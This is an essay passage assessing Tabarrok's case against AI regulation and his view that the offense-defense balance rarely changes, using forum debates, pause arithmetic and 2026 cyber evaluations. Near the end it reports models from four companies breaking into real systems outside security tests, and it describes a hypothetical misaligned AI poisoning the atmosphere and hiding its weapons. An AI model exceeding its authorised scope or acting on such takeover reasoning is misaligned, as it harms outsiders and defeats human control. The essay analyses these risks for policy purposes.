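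His first reason is that governments are short-sighted. He writes that nearly all the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country and after the next election. That is true if one counts future generations, but a 1 percent chance of extinction within 20 years also amounts to about 3.4 million American deaths on average, mostly among people alive today. A government that cared only about its own citizens would have ample reason to prevent extinction if it believed the risk was real.

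Governments also compete with each other. Tabarrok expects them to put AI into weapons, policing and propaganda whatever rules they set for companies, and he notes that armies in Ukraine and Israel were already using autonomous drones. Governments would also train larger models for their own purposes, perhaps with less skill at making them safe. Regulation might therefore slow AI as a whole while giving its most dangerous uses a larger share of the progress.

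Tabarrok uses nuclear technology as his precedent for government control of AI. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power, which stagnated, while racing to build the most dangerous weapons in history. The record is better than he suggests, though. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In his earlier essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok acknowledges that agreements and monitoring have restrained the technology. He also argues there that rules mainly bind people who obey them, which is a better reason for concern. A ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would stop a company like GE from using it for power stations, but it might not stop North Korea from using it for bombs.

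In the short term, Tabarrok expects politicians to protect well-organized groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions. At a Senate hearing in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok concludes that people who spread fear of AI cannot control which policies that fear helps to pass.

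His last example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Environmentalists won a law strong enough to constrain the government. Tabarrok says it now obstructs solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail, while oil and gas projects and highways have exemptions. Shell can afford the paperwork far more easily than a start-up making clean fuel. He expects AI rules to go wrong in the same way, especially if companies need a permit for each model.

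### Objections from readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, objected when Tabarrok posted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI. Kokotajlo wrote that supporters of regulation already know it often fails, but think a world without it is even more likely to end in disaster. He compared regulation to risky surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning. He argued that if the pessimists are wrong about the danger, drastic rules could themselves cause a catastrophe by creating a totalitarian state or by handing AI to governments that are worse than companies at controlling it. Kokotajlo's comparison holds only if disaster is probable without regulation, so much of this disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

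Another reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone would leave humanity's survival to companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered with the example of the farmer and added that companies' incentives are still badly misaligned in important ways. Cousin_it replied that democracy would be pointless if elected officials served only themselves, and that voters do care about what happens after the next election.

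On the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin said Tabarrok had shown that governments will regulate AI badly by default, but not that campaigning for specific rules does harm. Tabarrok replied that environmentalists had obtained the specific powers they asked for, and NEPA still backfired. Tlevin answered that this would be a fair guide to AI only if such failures were more common or more relevant than successes like the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded gasoline and CFCs. Tlevin has the stronger argument, because Tabarrok cites one failed law without tallying how other laws turned out, and in his own 2025 essay on externalities he treats the rules against leaded gasoline as a success.

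David Mathers, also on that forum, argued that a government can decide separately whether to regulate companies and whether to build military AI. Since companies do much of the basic research, rules that slow them would also slow military AI. This weakens Tabarrok's claim that regulation would favor the most dangerous uses, at least while armies depend on commercial models.

Mjreard, another commenter, argued that advocates should judge a proposal by what it adds to the policies that will exist anyway. Germany's energy policy may have been bad overall, but people who pushed for solar research in the early 2000s did not have to support closing nuclear plants. Similarly, experts who press for narrow rules against AI catastrophes compete with lobbyists who want something worse. Tabarrok called this fair but repeated that even narrow campaigns can feed a general fear of AI that others exploit.

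### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

In the LessWrong discussion, Matthew Barnett, the author of the low-wage forecast above, estimated what would be lost by delaying AI. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of the world's population died each year. If AI would end those deaths and only people alive today count, a one-year pause would lose 0.7 percent of humanity, or about 56 million lives. On Barnett's calculation, the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.2 percent.

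The required reduction depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how long the pause lasts:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction needed for a one-year pause | Reduction needed for a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 points | about 7 points |
| Half | 0.35 points | about 3.5 points |
| One-tenth | 0.07 points | about 0.7 points |

Counting future generations would lower these figures much further, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a short delay would not.

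Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who mainly want to help those alive today, a pause would have to improve the odds by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. He guessed that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would achieve half as much as a ten-year pause and improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett thought a gain that large was unlikely because he put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent. He thought a pause could plausibly achieve 0.7 points, but doubted people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. Neither offered evidence for the size of the effect.

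Barnett's calculation gives enormous weight to forgone benefits because it assumes AI would abolish death. Even so, for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, a one-year pause need only remove about a fourteenth of that risk to be justified. At 1 percent, the pause would have to remove 70 percent of the risk, which is a lot to expect.

### AI regulation since 2024

Tabarrok's most testable claim was that misalignment rules were outside every government's Overton window, the range of policies that politicians will seriously consider. This was too strong even in April 2024. In November 2023, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned about losing control of AI that does not follow human intent. As Mathers pointed out, the US commerce secretary had just appointed Paul Christiano, a leading misalignment researcher, to a top job at the government's AI Safety Institute. Oliver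 Sourbut, who worked at the equivalent British institute, said it was considering both misuse and misalignment. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March, makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control.

US states have since passed laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. These laws resemble the least demanding policy Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, public reporting on what companies' internal systems can do. Neither law makes a company prove that a model is safe before releasing it. California's governor had vetoed a stricter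 bill in 2024.

By September 2026, fear of losing control of AI had entered ordinary politics. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee's resignation over the risk of extinction became a major national story after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) objects that some people in the pro-growth abundance movement now want a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Clark reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior ones, have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Their request supports Tabarrok's admission that competition may push AI too fast, but they draw the opposite conclusion about government.

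The evidence on organized groups is mixed. A federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its Claude model on copyrighted books, but the company still had to face trial for downloading pirated copies (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Federal judges do not run for reelection, so the ruling is weak evidence of how elected politicians behave. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sides with AI developers on this question, describes the kind of lobbying Tabarrok predicted. It says copyright holders stepped up their efforts in 2025 to limit fair use through state AI laws and technical standards.

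His prediction about military pressure has held up best. In early 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic lift its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A private company was defending a limit that a government wanted to remove, as Tabarrok would expect. But the federal government applied this pressure while placing few restrictions on commercial AI, which supports Mathers's point that a government can pursue military AI without regulating companies.

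## Whether AI will favor attackers over defenders

Faster growth is a weak reason to press ahead with AI if the technology also lets a few people destroy a great deal. Governments with autonomous weapons are part of that danger, but cheap AI could also help criminals, terrorists or one determined person. How much it helps them depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance favors defense.

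Tabarrok argues in two essays that AI is unlikely to change the balance between attackers and defenders much. If he is right, misuse adds less to the risk of catastrophe than many people fear, and a pause like the one Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed is harder to justify.

### The historical record

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) looks at war, computing and biology. In his data, war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013 swing widely from year to year but have almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes.

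Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the internet economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. People in the 1970s might have expected disaster if they had known that terrorists would one day carry more computing power than IBM had ever produced. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable rise in the number or severity of biological attacks.

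Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because nearly every attacker must also defend. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps and threatens the same people. He calls this theory underdeveloped and puts more weight on the data. He expects AI to change the world enormously, but in the way the industrial revolution did, without small groups gaining the power to destroy whole countries. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts otherwise.

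### What the record leaves out

Ben Stewart objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance because they depend on many other things, including whether leaders choose to fight. Cannons made castles useless, and machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War. The balance shifted greatly in both cases, even though the death rate has no trend. The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe added, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), that better defenses can raise the death toll by making wars longer.

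O'Keefe also noticed that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict in the data killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have in each century since. One reader thought this was because wars now involve more countries. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population where it was fought but barely affected the world total. The reader may well be right, but a war that reaches most of the world at once is more dangerous to humanity than many separate local ones.

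Even if the balance between attackers and defenders is stable over centuries, a short imbalance can be enough for one society to conquer or destroy another. O'Keefe points out that this has happened many times in history, and that when the conquerors later lost their advantage, it was too late to help the societies they had defeated.

In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Wei Dai pointed out an exception to the idea that attackers must also defend. Someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to protect. David Manheim concluded that if Tabarrok has explained the past correctly, people should worry more about biological weapons, because the explanation does not apply to these weapons.

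The writer Gwern gave a reason why the worst weapons may be missing from the data. Nuclear powers could have built bombs far larger than any they deployed, or bombs designed to make much of the earth uninhabitable, but they had no use for them because they expected to go on living on Earth. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever had that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of people had it.

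Despite these objections, Tabarrok's historical evidence is still useful on war between states. Big changes in technology have not usually made such wars deadlier, so people who expect AI to do so need a specific reason. The record is much weaker evidence about individuals who want to kill as many people as possible.

### What defenders can afford

Tabarrok made a different argument in 2024 that does not depend on war statistics. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he compares fear of new weapons with earlier predictions that an oil shortage would cause civilization to collapse. If oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics company will switch to vegetable oil if $150 worth can replace a barrel. The company could lose at most $200 per barrel, and it will usually lose less.

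He applies the same reasoning to $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. Rather than lose all its carriers, the navy will buy any protection that works and costs less than the ships. In general, targets can afford to spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens greater losses.

A reader objected that this assumes protection stays cheap. Tabarrok conceded that defenders may face real extra costs but said people usually overestimate them. The concession matters because $10 billion is a very high ceiling on what the navy would spend on protection. If protecting the carrier cost $5 billion, the navy would pay, but an enemy with $10,000 would still have made carriers much more expensive to use.

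Defenders also need time to adapt. Tabarrok's other example is the long-range rifle, which made it easier to kill a president but did not lead to a wave of assassinations, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. Yet a rifleman killed President Kennedy in an open car in 1963, and presidents gave up open cars only after that. A country can survive losing a president and learn from it, which would be impossible after an attack that killed everyone.

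The argument works best when whoever pays for protection also bears the loss, as a navy does. Much of the internet depends on software that volunteers maintain for free. They don't have the money to prevent attacks that exploit its flaws, and they have little private reason to, because most of the damage falls on strangers. Tabarrok writes about this kind of externality elsewhere. *The dual use gap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that rich institutions may be able to defend themselves with AI, but that a three-person start-up or a lone maintainer cannot match them, and attackers can look for weak targets everywhere.

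### When better tools help both sides

AI that finds software flaws is useful to attackers, who want to exploit them, and to defenders, who want to fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides get better at the search. In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and fixes D, and the attacker can use whatever the defender missed:

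usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will have fixed about one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine. The last column of the table assumes instead that defenders fix only 40 percent of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 4.9 |
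| 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 57.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. A tenfold improvement from 5 to 50 gives the attacker five times as many usable flaws, while the same improvement from 10 to 100 leaves the attacker with none. But if defenders fix fewer than half of the flaws they find, the number the attacker can use keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw.

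Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for ground invasions, where a larger army can eventually guard the whole border. The pattern probably doesn't hold for missile defense. If each interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time, two missiles get through when both sides fire ten, and 20 get through when both fire 100, so extra spending on both sides favors the attacker. They think defensive drones might do better because enough of them could fill the air around a ship. Tabarrok's carrier may eventually be safe, but it could go through a dangerous period first.

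Speed can matter as much as scale. Another of Tabarrok's readers, finm, suggested that a fixed delay in defense could become serious as everything else gets faster, but wasn't sure it would. In an invented example, attackers need 60 days to exploit a new flaw, the software company needs 10 days to write a fix, and its customers need 20 days to install it. The fix is in place with 30 days to spare. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster but installation still takes 20 days, attackers need 6 days and defenders need 21. Customers are then exposed for 15 days, even though AI sped up the attackers and the programmers equally.

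### Cybersecurity in 2026

Tabarrok used cybersecurity as his first example of stability, and AI's abilities there have since grown very quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network's designers had not deliberately left a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

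AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Both evaluations are strong evidence that attacking has become easier, but they don't measure how much the same models help defenders, which also affects the balance.

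Defenders have used AI to find flaws. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Major technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit.

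These figures count repairs, not the flaws that remain. In the example above, the attacker's total eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, and a count of patches isn't enough to calculate that share. A patch also protects only the customers who install it.

Attacks have grown more slowly than the models' abilities. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there had been record patching but no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expected attackers to gain more because they can use AI more freely. A failed attack has little consequence for the attacker, while an automated defense that shuts down a hospital's computers by mistake does serious harm.

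Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of that may be existing criminals adopting new tools, so total attacks may not have risen as much. None of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new. Finding more flaws would not have saved the victims, who needed to fix known ones. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Many organizations have evidently not bought the protection that Tabarrok argued in 2024 they should want.

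Defenders have some extra time because the companies that own the best models can restrict who uses them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leaders on AISI's easier network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But a test that cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models cost only $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Seven months is enough to fix a lot of software if the people responsible for it have the staff and money. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, therefore recommends investing in AI research that helps defenders more than attackers.

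So far, 2026 looks more like Tabarrok's forecast than a collapse of the internet. But his claim about the burden of proof is weaker than it was in 2023, because people who expect AI to favor attackers can now point to measured AI abilities, weaknesses that organizations have long neglected, and a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### Biology and misaligned AI

Even if defenders win in cybersecurity, that would be poor evidence that they will win in biology. A software company can copy a fix to millions of computers almost for free, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Chris Said, another reader of Tabarrok's first essay, pointed out that attackers might create hundreds of viruses. Few people would want hundreds of vaccines, and there are limits to how well one vaccine can protect against many viruses. Society would then have to rely on isolation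 or air-cleaning methods such as ultraviolet light, which Said thought might have their own health risks.

The fall in sequencing costs is weak evidence as well. Sequencing reads DNA, which helps doctors identify a new disease at least as much as it helps someone create one. An attacker also needs knowledge and laboratory skill, and these may have been the main obstacles. If AI supplied much of that knowledge, the lack of past attacks would be a poor guide to the number of future ones.

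Unlike Tabarrok's historical attackers, a misaligned AI might also not have to worry that its weapons would harm it or be copied and used against it. O'Keefe gives the deliberately crude example of an AI that poisons the atmosphere. People would have to spend enormous sums to survive, while an AI that no longer needed human workers would have little to fear from bad air. The AI might also keep its inventions secret or build weapons that people cannot operate, so its victims could not copy them and strike back.

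Most of the cybersecurity evidence from 2026 is about people directing AI, but some is not. Martin reported that during security tests that summer, models from four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into real systems outside the test. These incidents show that an AI can attack outsiders whom nobody meant it to attack, in which case the company running the test is the first line of defense. They don't show that AI wants power, because the testers had asked the models to attack.
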